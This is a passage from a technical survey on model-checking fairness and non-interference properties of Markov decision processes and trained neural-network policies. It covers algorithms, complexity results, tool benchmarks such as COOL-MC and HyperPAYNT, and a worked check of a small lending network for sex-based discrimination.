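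The property "Some policy keeps A's and B's chances within 0.05 of each other" has coefficients 1 and −1, bound 0 and tolerance 0.05. Requiring A's chance to be at least twice B's takes coefficients 1 and −2. If all the coefficients are 1 and the runs share a start and a policy, the sum is the expected number of different targets a run visits.

### The algorithm in four steps

The running example in the 2025 paper has two starting states, s₁ and s₂, and two sets of target states, T₁ and T₂. The question is whether some policy makes the probability of reaching T₁ from s₁ equal to the average of two others, the probabilities of reaching T₂ from s₁ and from s₂. If P(s → T) stands for the probability of reaching T from s, the formula is:

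∃σ. P(s₁ → T₁) − ½P(s₁ → T₂) − ½P(s₂ → T₂) = 0

From s₁, a policy that keeps choosing action α reaches either T₁ or T₂ first, each with probability ½. After a visit to T₁, the run returns to s₁. Action β leads from s₁ to s₂, where the policy can keep the run forever.

The checker first splits the formula by starting state and policy. The first two terms concern runs from s₁, and the third concerns runs from s₂. A general policy can remember where a run began, so the checker can treat each group as if it had its own policy.

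*Step 2: record which targets the run has visited.* The checker replaces each state with several copies, one for each set of targets that a run may already have visited. The s₁ group has two targets, so each state gets up to four copies. The copies are needed because the best action in s₁ depends on which targets the run has visited. Reaching T₁ raises the sum and reaching T₂ lowers it, so to get a high value, a policy should try α at first, then switch to β once it has reached T₁, to avoid T₂.

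*Step 3: turn probabilities into expected rewards.* A run earns a target's coefficient as a reward on its first visit to that target, which here means 1 for T₁ and −½ for T₂. The expected total reward then equals the weighted sum of probabilities. Standard methods compute the highest and lowest expected reward in time polynomial in the size of the enlarged model. For the s₁ group, the highest value comes from taking α first and β after a visit to T₁:

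½ × 1 + ½ × (−½) = ¼

A policy that took α every time would eventually also reach T₂, so its value would be only ½ − ½ = 0. A policy gets the lowest value, −½, only if it never visits T₁ and is certain to reach T₂. From s₂, a policy can avoid T₂ or be certain of reaching it, so the third term lies between −½ and 0.

*Step 4: add the results and test the required value.*

| Group | Lowest | Highest |
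|---|---|---|
| Runs from s₁ | −½ | ¼ |
| Runs from s₂ | −½ | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | ¼ |

The required value, 0, lies between −1 and ¼, so a suitable policy exists. If the formula allows a tolerance ε, the checker widens the range by ε at each end. If the formula requires "at least q", the checker needs only the highest value.

The same steps settle both fairness claims about the lending model. A's chance contributes between 0.6 and 0.9, and B's, which is subtracted, contributes between −0.9 and −0.6. The difference can therefore be anything from −0.3 to 0.3. This range includes 0, so some policy treats the applicants exactly equally. It also includes differences larger than 0.05, so some policies exceed the tolerance.

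### Why the range has no gaps

Step 4 relies on general policies being able to attain every value of the weighted sum between the lowest and the highest. As with a single probability, it is enough to toss a biased coin at the start to choose between a policy that gives the lowest value and one that gives the highest. If the coin selects the first policy with probability λ, every probability in the formula becomes λ times its value under that policy plus 1 − λ times its value under the other. The same holds for the weighted sum.

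In the running example, the bias λ must satisfy λ × (−1) + (1 − λ) × ¼ = 0, which gives λ = 1/5. A policy that follows the lowest-value behaviour one time in five and the highest-value behaviour otherwise meets the requirement exactly. When a formula names several policies, each can use its own independent coin toss with the same bias, because each probability depends on only one policy.

This argument fails when a formula compares runs step by step. Suppose two copies of a model follow the same policy, which chooses once between α and β. Under "always α" or "always β", the copies take the same action with probability 1. If the policy instead chooses by a fair coin toss, each copy has its own toss, and the actions match with probability ½. Calculating the probabilities for the two deterministic policies would not reveal this value. Relational properties exclude such comparisons, so the algorithm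 does not contradict the undecidability proofs for HyperPCTL and PHL, but it also cannot check the stepwise versions of non-interference.

### A path puzzle inside the simple policies

Gerlach and colleagues prove hardness for memoryless deterministic policies using the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether, on a map of towns and one-way roads, some route from a given town visits every town exactly once.

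Suppose the map has four towns. The translation builds an MDP in which a fair coin sends each run either to the first town or into a corridor:

1. In the corridor there are no choices. The run survives each of three steps with probability ½ and then reaches a state b. Its total probability of reaching b is therefore ½ × ⅛ = 1/16.
2. In each town, the policy chooses a road or stops. A run that takes a road arrives in the next town with probability ½ and is otherwise lost. A run that stops goes to a state a.
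3. The question is whether some policy reaches a and b with equal probability.

A policy that stops in the first town reaches a with probability ½. Each road it takes before stopping halves this probability, to ¼ after one road, ⅛ after two and 1/16 after three. Only a route of exactly three roads matches the probability for b.

A memoryless deterministic policy cannot visit a town twice on such a route, because it would choose the same road as before and the run would loop until it was lost. The three roads must therefore link four different towns, which makes the route a Hamiltonian path. Conversely, any Hamiltonian path gives a policy that makes the two probabilities equal. The same construction works for any number of towns if the corridor has a matching length.

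The question becomes easy when policies can use memory. If two of the four towns are connected by roads in both directions and no road leads to the other two, the map has no Hamiltonian path. But a policy that counts its moves can cross between the two connected towns three times and then stop, which gives exactly 1/16. So a "yes" for general policies doesn't show that a Hamiltonian path exists.

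"Strongly" means the problem stays NP-hard even if every number in the input is small. The MDP for a map of n towns has only 2n + 3 states, and all its probabilities are 0, ½ or 1, so the difficulty comes from the choice of route rather than complicated arithmetic.

Gerlach and colleagues prove ordinary NP-hardness for approximate equality. Their translation needs a tolerance below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for a map of n towns to keep routes of different lengths distinguishable, so at a tolerance of 0.05 it works only for maps of up to three towns. The proof therefore does not show that checking is hard at the tolerances a lender or regulator would choose.

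### Which questions become cheaper

The advantage of general policies depends on the comparison. The following table covers properties that compare two probabilities of reaching a target:

| Question | General policies | Memoryless deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy, or a pair of policies, make the probabilities equal? | polynomial | strongly NP-complete |
| Can one policy, or a pair, bring them within a given positive tolerance? | polynomial | NP-complete |
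| Can one policy make the first larger, or make the two differ? | polynomial | in NP, with no proof of hardness |
| Can a pair of policies do so? | polynomial | polynomial |

In the last row the two classes give the same answer, because each probability has its own policy.

The usual fairness claim, "every lender keeps the two chances within 0.05 of each other", belongs in the third row. Its negation is that some policy makes the chances differ by more than 0.05. Gerlach and colleagues leave open whether such questions are ever NP-hard for memoryless deterministic policies. Their hardness result applies to finding a fair policy, as a designer might do before training.

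### The cost of many targets

The second step of the algorithm can be slow because the checker has to track which target sets a run has visited. With ten target sets, a model with 1,000 states may grow to 1,000 × 2¹⁰ states, or about a million. The running time is polynomial in the size of this enlarged model, and therefore exponential in the number of different target sets.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Suppose a robot has to visit ten rooms. The probabilities of visiting each room add up to at least 10 only if the robot is certain to visit them all, so a relational property can express "reach all the targets with certainty". Earlier work showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of targets is part of the input. Relational reachability is therefore PSPACE-hard, and the algorithm solves it in exponential time, but its exact complexity is unknown.

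Any one of the following conditions makes the general problem polynomial:

- *The number of different target sets is fixed.* A fairness formula that compares any number of applicants' chances of reaching "granted" has a single target set.
- *A run that reaches a target stays there.* It cannot go on to collect other targets, so the ten-target model grows to at most 11,000 states.
- *Each probability has its own policy.* The checker then records visits to only one target at a time, which at most doubles the model.

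The lending formula meets the first two conditions, and so do many other comparisons of final outcomes.

### Events that repeat for ever

In 2026, Gerlach and colleagues extended the method to the probability that a run visits a target infinitely often. A finite record of past visits doesn't help with such an event, because it depends only on where the run ends up.

The solution uses end components, which are parts of an MDP where a policy can keep a run forever and every state is reachable from every other. Under any policy, a run settles in some end component with probability 1. The algorithm merges each maximal end component into a single state, then adds a final state for each combination of targets that a policy can visit infinitely often while staying in that component. This reduces visiting a target infinitely often to reaching a suitable final state, so the four steps apply as before.

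For example, suppose a mobile clinic returns to its depot after visiting village 1 but stays in village 2 once it gets there. The depot and village 1 form one end component, and village 2 forms another. From the first, the clinic can either keep visiting village 1 forever or leave for village 2. Depending on the policy, the difference between the two villages' probabilities of being visited forever ranges from −1 to 1. Tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between the two options gives a difference of 0.

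With an unlimited number of targets, this version of the problem is strongly NP-complete over general policies, so it is no harder than reaching each target once, which is PSPACE-hard. Gerlach and colleagues explain that a policy that keeps returning to all the targets doesn't have to remember which ones it has already reached, as it would if it had to reach each of them once. If the number of targets is fixed, the problem can again be solved in polynomial time. Over memoryless deterministic policies, the equality question remains strongly NP-complete even with two targets.

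They tested this extension on the token-passing ring of Israeli and Jalfon. For a ring of 20 processes, a model with 1,048,575 states, their tool confirmed in 559 seconds that two neighbours have equal chances of holding a token infinitely often. HyperProb, which translates the problem into conditions for a general-purpose solver, ran out of memory on a ring of ten processes with 1,023 states. The tools were solving equivalent problems, because the answer for this property is the same over all policies as over only the simple ones.

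### Several requirements at once

A designer often wants one policy to meet several requirements at once, so checking each requirement separately is not enough. For example, one policy may refuse applicant A with probability at least 0.3, and another may grant A the loan with probability at least 0.8, but no single policy can do both.

Gerlach and colleagues therefore introduce an unknown for each action in each state, equal to the expected number of times the policy takes that action there. One set of equations sets the expected number of arrivals in each state equal to the expected number of departures. Each requirement becomes another linear condition on the same unknowns, and linear programming can find a solution or prove that none exists.

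For the lender that can fund three loans per four applications, the two requirements are 0.6 + 0.3p = 0.75 and 0.6 + 0.3q = 0.75, where p and q are the probabilities of approving A and B. The solution is p = q = ½, which means choosing approval or review with equal probability.

Combined requirements can be checked in polynomial time in the same special cases as before, except when they require two chances to differ by more than some margin, such as 0.05. Either chance may be the larger one, so each requirement of this kind can be met in two ways, and ten of them can produce 1,024 separate linear programs. Gerlach and colleagues prove that the problem with such requirements is strongly NP-complete, even with a single target that runs never leave. Requiring only that two chances not be equal does not cause this growth.

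As an example, they simulate a six-sided die with coins. The policy can choose the coin's bias at each toss, as long as the probability of a 0 stays between 0.59 and 0.61. The fast dice roller, a well-known procedure, can make the six outcomes equally likely up to a tolerance of 0.13, while Knuth and Yao's procedure can do no better than 0.15. The tool that Gerlach and colleagues released in 2026 did not yet support combined requirements.

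### How fast the tools were in 2026

Gerlach and colleagues built their tool on Storm and compared it with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT, which accepts or rejects whole families of policies at once. Both older tools consider only memoryless deterministic policies. All three ran on one core of a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a one-hour time limit.

The timing-attack benchmark (TA) uses the careless RSA implementation, and the thread-scheduling benchmark (TS) uses the program that counts down a secret number. In both, a policy decides which thread runs next and the starting state contains the secret. In the earlier timing-attack models, the thread scheduler was fixed and the policy represented the key, so their running times are not comparable with these.

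| Benchmark | States | New tool | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA, one policy | 423 | under 1 s | 3,055 s | under 1 s |
| TA, one policy | 13,039 | under 1 s | out of memory | 21 s |
| TA, one policy | 307,175 | 25 s | out of memory | over 1 h |
| TA, one policy | 1,425,379 | 556 s | out of memory | over 1 h |
| TA, two policies | 423 | under 1 s | not supported | under 1 s |
| TA, two policies | 13,039 | under 1 s | not supported | 115 s |
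| TA, two policies | 307,175 | 23 s | not supported | over 1 h |
| TA, two policies | 1,425,379 | 560 s | not supported | over 1 h |
| TS | 252 | under 1 s | 112 s | under 1 s |
| TS | 2,412 | under 1 s | out of memory | 2 s |
| TS | 60,012 | under 1 s | out of memory | 1,076 s |
| TS | 240,012 | under 1 s | out of memory | over 1 h |

The fairest comparison is the two-policy version of TA. Each probability there has its own policy, so the answer is the same for memoryless deterministic policies as for general ones, and the new tool and HyperPAYNT solve equivalent problems. In the one-policy version of TA and in TS, the older tools check a narrower claim, which could be true when the general claim is false, but every run that finished found that the property does not hold.

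These totals include the time each tool takes to prepare the model. The new tool's check took less than a second in every row of the table, and almost all of its 556 seconds on the model with 1.4 million states went into building that model. HyperPAYNT's search took only 20 of its 1,076 seconds on the TS model with 60,012 states, and 2 of its 115 seconds on the two-policy TA model with 13,039, so much of its disadvantage on these models comes from steps other than the search. By contrast, HyperProb's solver took 2,858 of the tool's 3,055 seconds on the 423-state model.

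The robot mazes are a better test of the search, because they are small but have many policies. HyperPAYNT needed 2,487 seconds for one maze with 25 states, while the new tool finished each of the seven mazes in under a second. However, the new tool checked general policies and HyperPAYNT checked only simple ones, and for that maze the two checks give different answers.

The number of states alone does not predict the new tool's running time. The tool took 1,761 seconds on a coin-tossing model with 159,603 states. Nearly all of that time was spent on the calculation, because the model contains many cycles and the estimates of expected reward converge slowly. An earlier version took 218 seconds in 2025, and Gerlach and colleagues attribute the slowdown to changes in Storm. The new tool reached the time limit on a password check with 985,605 states.

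By default, the tool approximates expected rewards with a relative error of at most one in a million. If the required value lies too close to an end of the range, the algorithm can return "inconclusive". A claim that two probabilities are exactly equal under every policy is especially hard to settle, because a tiny error at either end is enough to make the result inconclusive. The 2025 version could also compute the values exactly, though this may be much slower.

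Each TA test compares only two keys, 0 and 1, and only one value of the attacker's count. One difference is enough to refute the full requirement, but confirming it for a four-bit key would take 1,080 comparisons, one for each pair of the 16 keys at each of the nine possible counts. Computing the highest and lowest probability of each count for all keys at once would reduce this to 18 calculations.

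The "no" verdicts are weak evidence that the programs themselves are at fault. If a general policy can see the secret, two probabilities are equal under every policy only if no policy can change either of them. A thread scheduler with any influence over the attacker's count could use it to signal the key, even if the encryption always took the same time. Ruling out such schedulers would require restricting what the policy can see, which the algorithm does not support. Gerlach and colleagues list models with partial observation as future work.

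## What changes once training has fixed the policy?

A trained policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, because in each state it either takes a known action or picks among actions with known probabilities. If the MDP is finite and the policy is memoryless, whether deterministic or randomised, the chain is also finite and has at most as many states as the MDP. In 2018, two years before the undecidability results for MDPs, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour proved that HyperPCTL is decidable for such chains.

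The difference between simple and general policies also disappears. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action in each state, so it has only one policy. A tool that searches only memoryless deterministic policies therefore gives the right answer for the chain.

### The algorithm for Markov chains

Take again the trained lender that samples its actions and gives A a 0.753 chance of a loan and B a 0.747 chance. The algorithm of Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour checks the fairness formula, now without its policy quantifier, as follows:

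1. Form every combination of states that the state quantifiers can pick. With two quantifiers and four states there are 16 pairs.
2. Compute each probability in the formula for every pair by solving linear equations.
3. Work outwards from the smallest parts of the formula and mark the pairs where each part is true. "The gap is at most 0.05" is true for A's and B's files, where the gap is 0.006, and false for "granted" and "refused", where it is 1.
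4. For each "for every state" quantifier, check that the marked part is true whichever state the quantifier picks. For "there is a state", one suitable state is enough.

Only one of the 16 pairs has A's file as its first state and B's as its second, and the gap for that pair is small enough, so the formula is true.

For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, but the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of state quantifiers. If the solver uses ordinary elimination, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of equations, doubling the size of the chain multiplies that time by 8 for one quantifier, 64 for two and 512 for three. Memory use grows exponentially with the number of quantifiers.

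Some growth of this kind is hard to avoid, because the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers. The proof uses a chain with only two states, one labelled x and one not, and a run can never leave the state it starts in. Picking the labelled state stands for "true" and picking the other for "false", so a formula with n state quantifiers can express any logical puzzle of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that …" with n variables. The hardness comes from long strings of quantifiers. Most fairness and secrecy formulas need only two, so the size of the chain matters more for them.

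### Building the chain from a network

COOL-MC, the software behind the sepsis study, builds the chain without first building the whole MDP. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced the tool, which works as follows:

1. Start from the initial state and feed its features to the network.
2. Read off the action that the network chooses.
3. Look up this action in the description of the MDP, and add every state it can lead to, with its probability.
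4. Repeat these steps for each new state, skipping states that no longer matter for the query.
5. When there are no new states left, pass the chain to the model checker Storm.

The tool uses only the network's output, so the method does not depend on the number of layers or the type of network. It must query the network once for each reachable state. In the 2022 tests, building the chain took much longer than checking it. For an agent that avoids two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid, COOL-MC took 3,106 seconds to build the chain and 226 seconds to check it. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP.

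In a case study in *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year the network decides for each bridge whether to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace it, within a budget that refills every four years.

Storm found a 3.5% probability that at least one bridge fails. The best possible policy has a failure probability of zero, so the network had not learned to use its budget well enough. Gross made up some of the deterioration rates, so the figure applies to the model and is only weak evidence about real bridges.

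The savings from building only the chain vary widely:

| Model | MDP states | Chain states | MDP transitions | Chain transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

In the obstacle model, the policy still reaches nearly every state because the obstacles move at random. Most of the reduction in size comes from dropping the transitions of actions the network does not take. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, the chain had almost three million states, and the check failed.

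The size of the chain also depends on the query. COOL-MC needed only 5,174 states to compute the 36% probability that some bridge falls into poor condition. Once a bridge is in poor condition, the answer for that run is known, so the tool does not need to follow the run further.

### Policies that sample their actions

The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled a randomised policy by always taking its most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead builds the Markov chain from the policy's actual action probabilities. To find the probability of moving to a given state, the method takes every action with positive probability, multiplies that probability by the chance that the action leads to the state, and adds up the results. For example, if the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to state B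 with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

In one test, based on the video game *Crazy Climber*, the shortcut of assuming that the policy always takes its most probable action gave a wrong answer. Under that assumption the climber never collides with a falling object, but the trained policy, which samples its actions, collides with probability 1. In two other games the shortcut happened to give the right figures.

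| Test | States, most probable action | States, true policy | States, full MDP | Time, most probable action | Time, true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 123 | 496 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| *Crazy Climber* | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |

In all three tests, the true policy reached every state of the MDP, so fixing the policy did not reduce the number of states. This is probably common, because networks that output probabilities usually give every action a nonzero probability. Checking the full MDP took at most two seconds because it requires no network queries, but it shows only what the best or worst policy could do.

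Exact equality is also too strict a requirement for a sampling policy. Training adjusts a network's probabilities by small amounts, so two applicants who should have equal chances will almost never get exactly equal ones. A formula for such a policy needs a tolerance, like the lender's 0.05.

### What a comparison costs

Once COOL-MC has produced a chain, comparing two final probabilities takes two ordinary queries. In the bridge model, to find out whether people who depend on bridge 3 face the same risk as those who depend on bridge 1, a checker would compute the probability that each bridge fails and subtract one from the other. If the comparison involves two starting states, as in the lending example, COOL-MC would have to build the chain from both, and the parts built from each state would often overlap.

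A step-by-step comparison needs self-composition, which pairs up the states of two copies of the chain. The chain with 5,174 states has about 26.8 million pairs. Its 31,494 transitions give about 992 million joint transitions, because each transition in one copy can occur with any transition in the other. This chain may be unsuitable, because it leaves out what happens after a bridge reaches poor condition. The larger chain, with 27,856 states, has about 776 million pairs and 52 billion joint transitions.

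These are upper limits. The bridge model's state includes the year, and two copies that start together stay in the same year until one stops. Most pairs of states from different years are therefore unreachable, which could make the combined chain many times smaller. The obstacle model's state has no such time variable, and its million states give up to a trillion pairs.

Gross did not run either kind of comparison between bridges, but did rank the network's inputs by how strongly a small change in each affects its output. Bridge 1's condition scores 2.1, bridge 2's 1.3 and bridge 3's 0.9, which Gross describes as a bias towards bridge 1. But the ranking does not show that bridge 1 is safer. When Gross replaced bridge 1's exact rating with one of three coarse levels, the overall failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. Finding out whether the bias leads to unequal risks would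 require computing each bridge's risk.

Another of Gross's experiments comes closer to a multi-run property. The network might neglect maintenance towards the end of the 20 years, because failures after that do not count. To test this, Gross changed the network's input so that it always showed the last four-year budget period, and computed the failure probability again. It rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, so the displayed year clearly affects the risk of failure. The experiment compares two policies on one model and resembles Goguen and Meseguer's definition of non-interference, in which one changes an input and looks for a change in the output.

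Whether a requirement holds can depend on whether it limits the difference or the ratio between probabilities, as a similar experiment shows. Gross fixed the year within the budget period that is shown to the network, and computed the probability that the network ever uses up its budget. This probability ranged from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 200,000, depending on the year shown. A formula that limits the difference between two such probabilities to 0.001 would therefore be true, but one that lets one be at most three times the other, like the differential privacy requirement for the survey, would be false, because the largest is 34 times the smallest.

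Published work of this kind does not seem to automate comparisons between runs. COOL-MC takes formulas in PCTL, which cannot relate two starting states, so its users must compare them by hand. A second case study, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), checks a network that orders blood platelets and reports a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps, which is also a property of single runs. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists no tool for fairness or non-interference across runs either. The steps needed for such a check all exist, though, and comparing final probabilities takes little more than a subtraction.

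### When someone else still has choices

Fixing the agent's policy removes all choice from the model only if nobody else acts in it. A journalist decides what to ask the office assistant, applicants decide which documents to send to the lender, and a robot may share a corridor with people. If the designer knows how these others behave, the transition probabilities can include their behaviour. Otherwise the model is still an MDP, but its policies now describe what the others might do, and the requirement must hold for every such policy. The earlier difficulties all apply again, including undecidability for step-by-step comparisons.

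The robot and janitor that Gerlach and colleagues study are an example. The robot starts in the lower left corner of a square grid, moves right until it reaches the edge, and then moves up to its target in the upper right corner. The janitor can stop it by standing in the cell that it wants to enter next. The requirement is that the robot's probability of arriving differ by at most 0.00001 between any two janitor policies:

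∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. |P(◇arrived(σ₁)) − P(◇arrived(σ₂))| ≤ 0.00001

Both runs start in the same state, and σ₁ and σ₂ are policies for the janitor alone. The requirement relates the two runs to each other, so the checker only has to compute the robot's highest and lowest probabilities of arriving.

| Grid | Janitor starts | States | Requirement holds? | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | at the robot's target | 994,803 | yes | 7 s |
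| 100 × 100 | next to the target | 1,004,701 | no | 6 s |
| 200 × 200 | at the robot's target | 7,979,603 | yes | 53 s |
| 200 × 200 | next to the target | 8,019,401 | no | 48 s |

Building the models took most of the time, and the calculation took at most 12 seconds. The tool ran out of memory on a 300 × 300 grid, with about 27 million states. HyperPAYNT solved the 10 × 10 version in under a second but did not finish the 100 × 100 one within an hour.

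The two cases are extreme. A janitor who starts at the target can never get in the robot's way, while one who starts next to it can always stop the robot. The tests show that the method handles large models, but not how well it works when the janitor's influence is slight and close to the tolerance.

The robot also follows a one-sentence rule, whereas building the model for a trained robot would require querying its network. COOL-MC processed about 545 states per second in the bridge study. At that rate, a model with eight million states would take about four hours to build, though querying the network for many states at once could shorten this considerably. The final calculation would be the same kind as before, because it does not depend on whether a rule or a network chose the robot's moves.

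### What an attacker can remember

Memoryless deterministic policies are enough for the janitor, because each probability has its own policy. For other requirements, treating the attacker as memoryless is a security assumption that may be false.

Suppose an assistant holds a secret number from 1 to 8 and answers questions of the form "Is it above k?" The attacker sees the same prompt before each question. A memoryless deterministic attacker therefore asks the same question every time and learns only whether the number is above that one k. An attacker with memory can start by asking whether the number is above 4, choose each later question based on the answers so far, and identify the number in three questions. A check limited to memoryless deterministic attackers would greatly understate the leak.

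The same would have happened in the four mazes where the verdict changed from "true" to "false" for general policies. If an attacker with memory had chosen those policies, all four apparent guarantees would have failed.

Considering all general policies can be too cautious, because such a policy can base its choices on the secret and so reveal it. A realistic attacker remembers everything but sees only public information. Modelling this attacker requires partial observation, and many of the corresponding problems are then undecidable. Modellers can approximate the attacker by adding a limited record of public events to the state and requiring the same choice in all states with the same record. HyperPAYNT supports such constraints.

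### Agents with memory of their own

COOL-MC requires memoryless policies. For a recurrent network, each state of the induced chain would also have to include the network's memory, making the chain far too large to build. Researchers who verify recurrent networks usually treat the memory as a list of real numbers and reason about ranges of values at once.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, prove that checking requirements with a fixed time limit is decidable, and that checking requirements without one is undecidable in general. Their agents can have memory, and the environment's state can consist of real numbers. The environment may respond in several ways, with no probabilities assigned to them, and a requirement must hold in every possible run.

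The first result applies to networks built from pieces that are each linear, such as the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One step of such a network and its environment can be written as a finite list of linear inequalities plus some yes-or-no variables that record which piece applies, and ten steps as ten such lists. A solver can then search for a run that violates the requirement, and if it finds none, the requirement holds. Without a time limit, the number of lists is not fixed. Hosseini and colleagues can still prove some of these requirements by finding a set of states that contains every starting state, that no run can leave, and in which no state violates the requirement.

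Checking time can rise steeply with the number of steps covered. For a simulated moon lander controlled by a recurrent network with two layers of 32 units, Hosseini and colleagues checked whether its tilt could exceed a limit after a given number of steps. Checking two steps took a tenth of a second, five took about 50 seconds, and ten took between 396 and 553 seconds. An older method reached the 10,000-second time limit at six steps. But they needed less than 12 seconds to prove that one network keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. The proofs apply to approximations of these tasks, because the researchers replaced curves in the physics with straight pieces.

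All of these requirements concern single runs, but the decidability result should extend to some comparisons of two runs. Two landers modelled side by side still form a system of linear pieces, and "the two tilts differ by at most 0.1 after five steps" is a pair of linear inequalities. The modeller would have to give both landers the same wind, since different winds alone could make the tilts differ. Ten steps of two landers involve about as many unknowns as 20 steps of one, which is twice the length of the longest moon-lander test that Hosseini and colleagues report. The method would also not handle probabilities, so it could not check whether two applicants have similar chances of a loan.

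### Estimates for recurrent networks

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask a narrower question about agents with memory. They fix the agent's current situation, such as a robot facing an obstacle, and ask what share of its possible memory contents would lead it to choose a bad action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT problem, so they estimate it by sampling.

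The main difficulty is that most combinations of numbers never occur in the agent's memory. RNN-ProVe first records which memory contents arise during training and uses them to train a second network to recognise realistic ones. The method then draws memory contents at random, discards those the second network classifies as unrealistic, and counts how often the agent misbehaves with the rest.

On a four-by-four grid, an exact method that used the same filter found a share of 1.43% in 216 seconds. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, with an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence. Sampling without the filter gave 24%, because it counted failures that could never happen. On a 16-by-16 grid, the exact method did not finish within 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79%, but with a possible error of 2.6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to just over 3%.

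The recurrent layers in these navigation tests had only 4 to 12 units. The stated error also depends on whether training visited enough of the memory contents that can occur later, and the statistical bound alone cannot guarantee that it did.

An estimate like RNN-ProVe's cannot directly replace a probability in a fairness formula. RNN-ProVe measures how much of the realistic memory space leads to a bad action, but the probabilities in a fairness formula depend on how often each memory arises when the agent is running. A rare history can take up as much of that space as a common one. Each estimate also covers only one decision, while a loan may depend on several.

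### What abstraction costs a comparison

Continuous states, such as a position in metres or an income in euros, raise a similar problem, because a chain cannot list infinitely many of them. The usual solution is abstraction, which groups similar states into regions and treats each region as one state. The network may choose different actions in different parts of a region, so the abstract model has to allow all of those actions.

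COOL-MC already offers a discrete version of this. Gross and colleagues consider a taxi whose fuel gauge does not distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool lets the taxi take any action that the network would choose at one of these levels, which turns the chain back into an MDP. Storm then computes the best and worst case for each probability, and the true value lies between them. With continuous states, the transition probabilities can also vary within a region. Gross and Spieker describe a method by Bacci and Parker (2022) that handles this by giving each transition a range of probabilities, but they note that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

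The ranges can become much wider than necessary. Hosseini and colleagues give an example of a small recurrent network whose output is always exactly zero. A fast method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 on the output after one, two and three steps, because it doesn't account for two units that depend on the same inputs and cancel each other out. Their exact method tracks this dependence and gets the right answer, but it takes much longer. Marzari and colleagues also report that such errors grow with the number of steps in methods that follow an agent over many steps.

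Wide ranges are a bigger problem for comparisons than for single-run requirements. Suppose an abstraction shows that A's chance of a loan is between 0.70 and 0.80 and B's is between 0.72 and 0.82. These ranges prove that both chances are at least 0.6, but they don't determine whether the chances are within 0.05 of each other, because the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.12. Separately computed ranges can never prove exact equality unless they shrink to single points.

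Smaller regions give narrower ranges but increase the number of states. If a state has six continuous features and the modeller divides each into ten bands, there are a million regions. Dividing each into 20 bands gives 64 million, and a step-by-step comparison would involve up to about 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs of regions.

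## What does it cost to compare two inputs inside the neural network?

Listing every state is impossible when incomes, distances or delays can take any value in a range. A solver can instead analyze the network's formula without the environment. It takes two copies of the trained network, gives them inputs that differ only in a protected or secret feature, and searches for a pair that leads to different outputs. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network gives the same output for both inputs in every pair, even if there are infinitely many pairs. This is self-composition applied to one decision instead of a whole run. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of units in the network, and the second copy doubles that number.

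### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's network has two inputs. The income x is in units of €10,000 and lies between 0 and 6, and the sex s is 0 for applicant A and 1 for applicant B. The network has two hidden ReLU units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)

h₂ = max(0, 4 − x − s)

score = h₁ − h₂

It approves the loan if the score is above zero and refuses it otherwise. To check whether sex can change the decision, a solver takes two copies of the formula, with the same x in both but s = 0 in one and s = 1 in the other.

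Each ReLU unit offers two cases. Either x is at least 2 and h₁ equals x − 2, or x is below 2 and h₁ equals 0. Once the solver has picked a case for every unit, both scores are linear in x, and linear programming can decide whether the two decisions can differ. The two copies contain four units, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of cases. Only four of them can occur here, because all the units depend on the same income:

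| Income x | A's score | B's score | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | x − 4 | x − 3 | both refused |
| 2 to 3 | 2x − 6 | 2x − 5 | differ if x is above 2.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 2x − 6 | x − 2 | both approved above 3 |
| above 4 | x − 2 | x − 2 | both approved |

At an income of €28,000, A's score is −0.4 and B's is 0.6, so the network refuses A and approves B. This pair is a counterexample. The network discriminates at every income above €25,000 and up to €30,000.

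### Why the worst case is exponential

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and two copies have up to 2²ⁿ. With 20 units, the count rises from about a million to about a trillion. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single copy.

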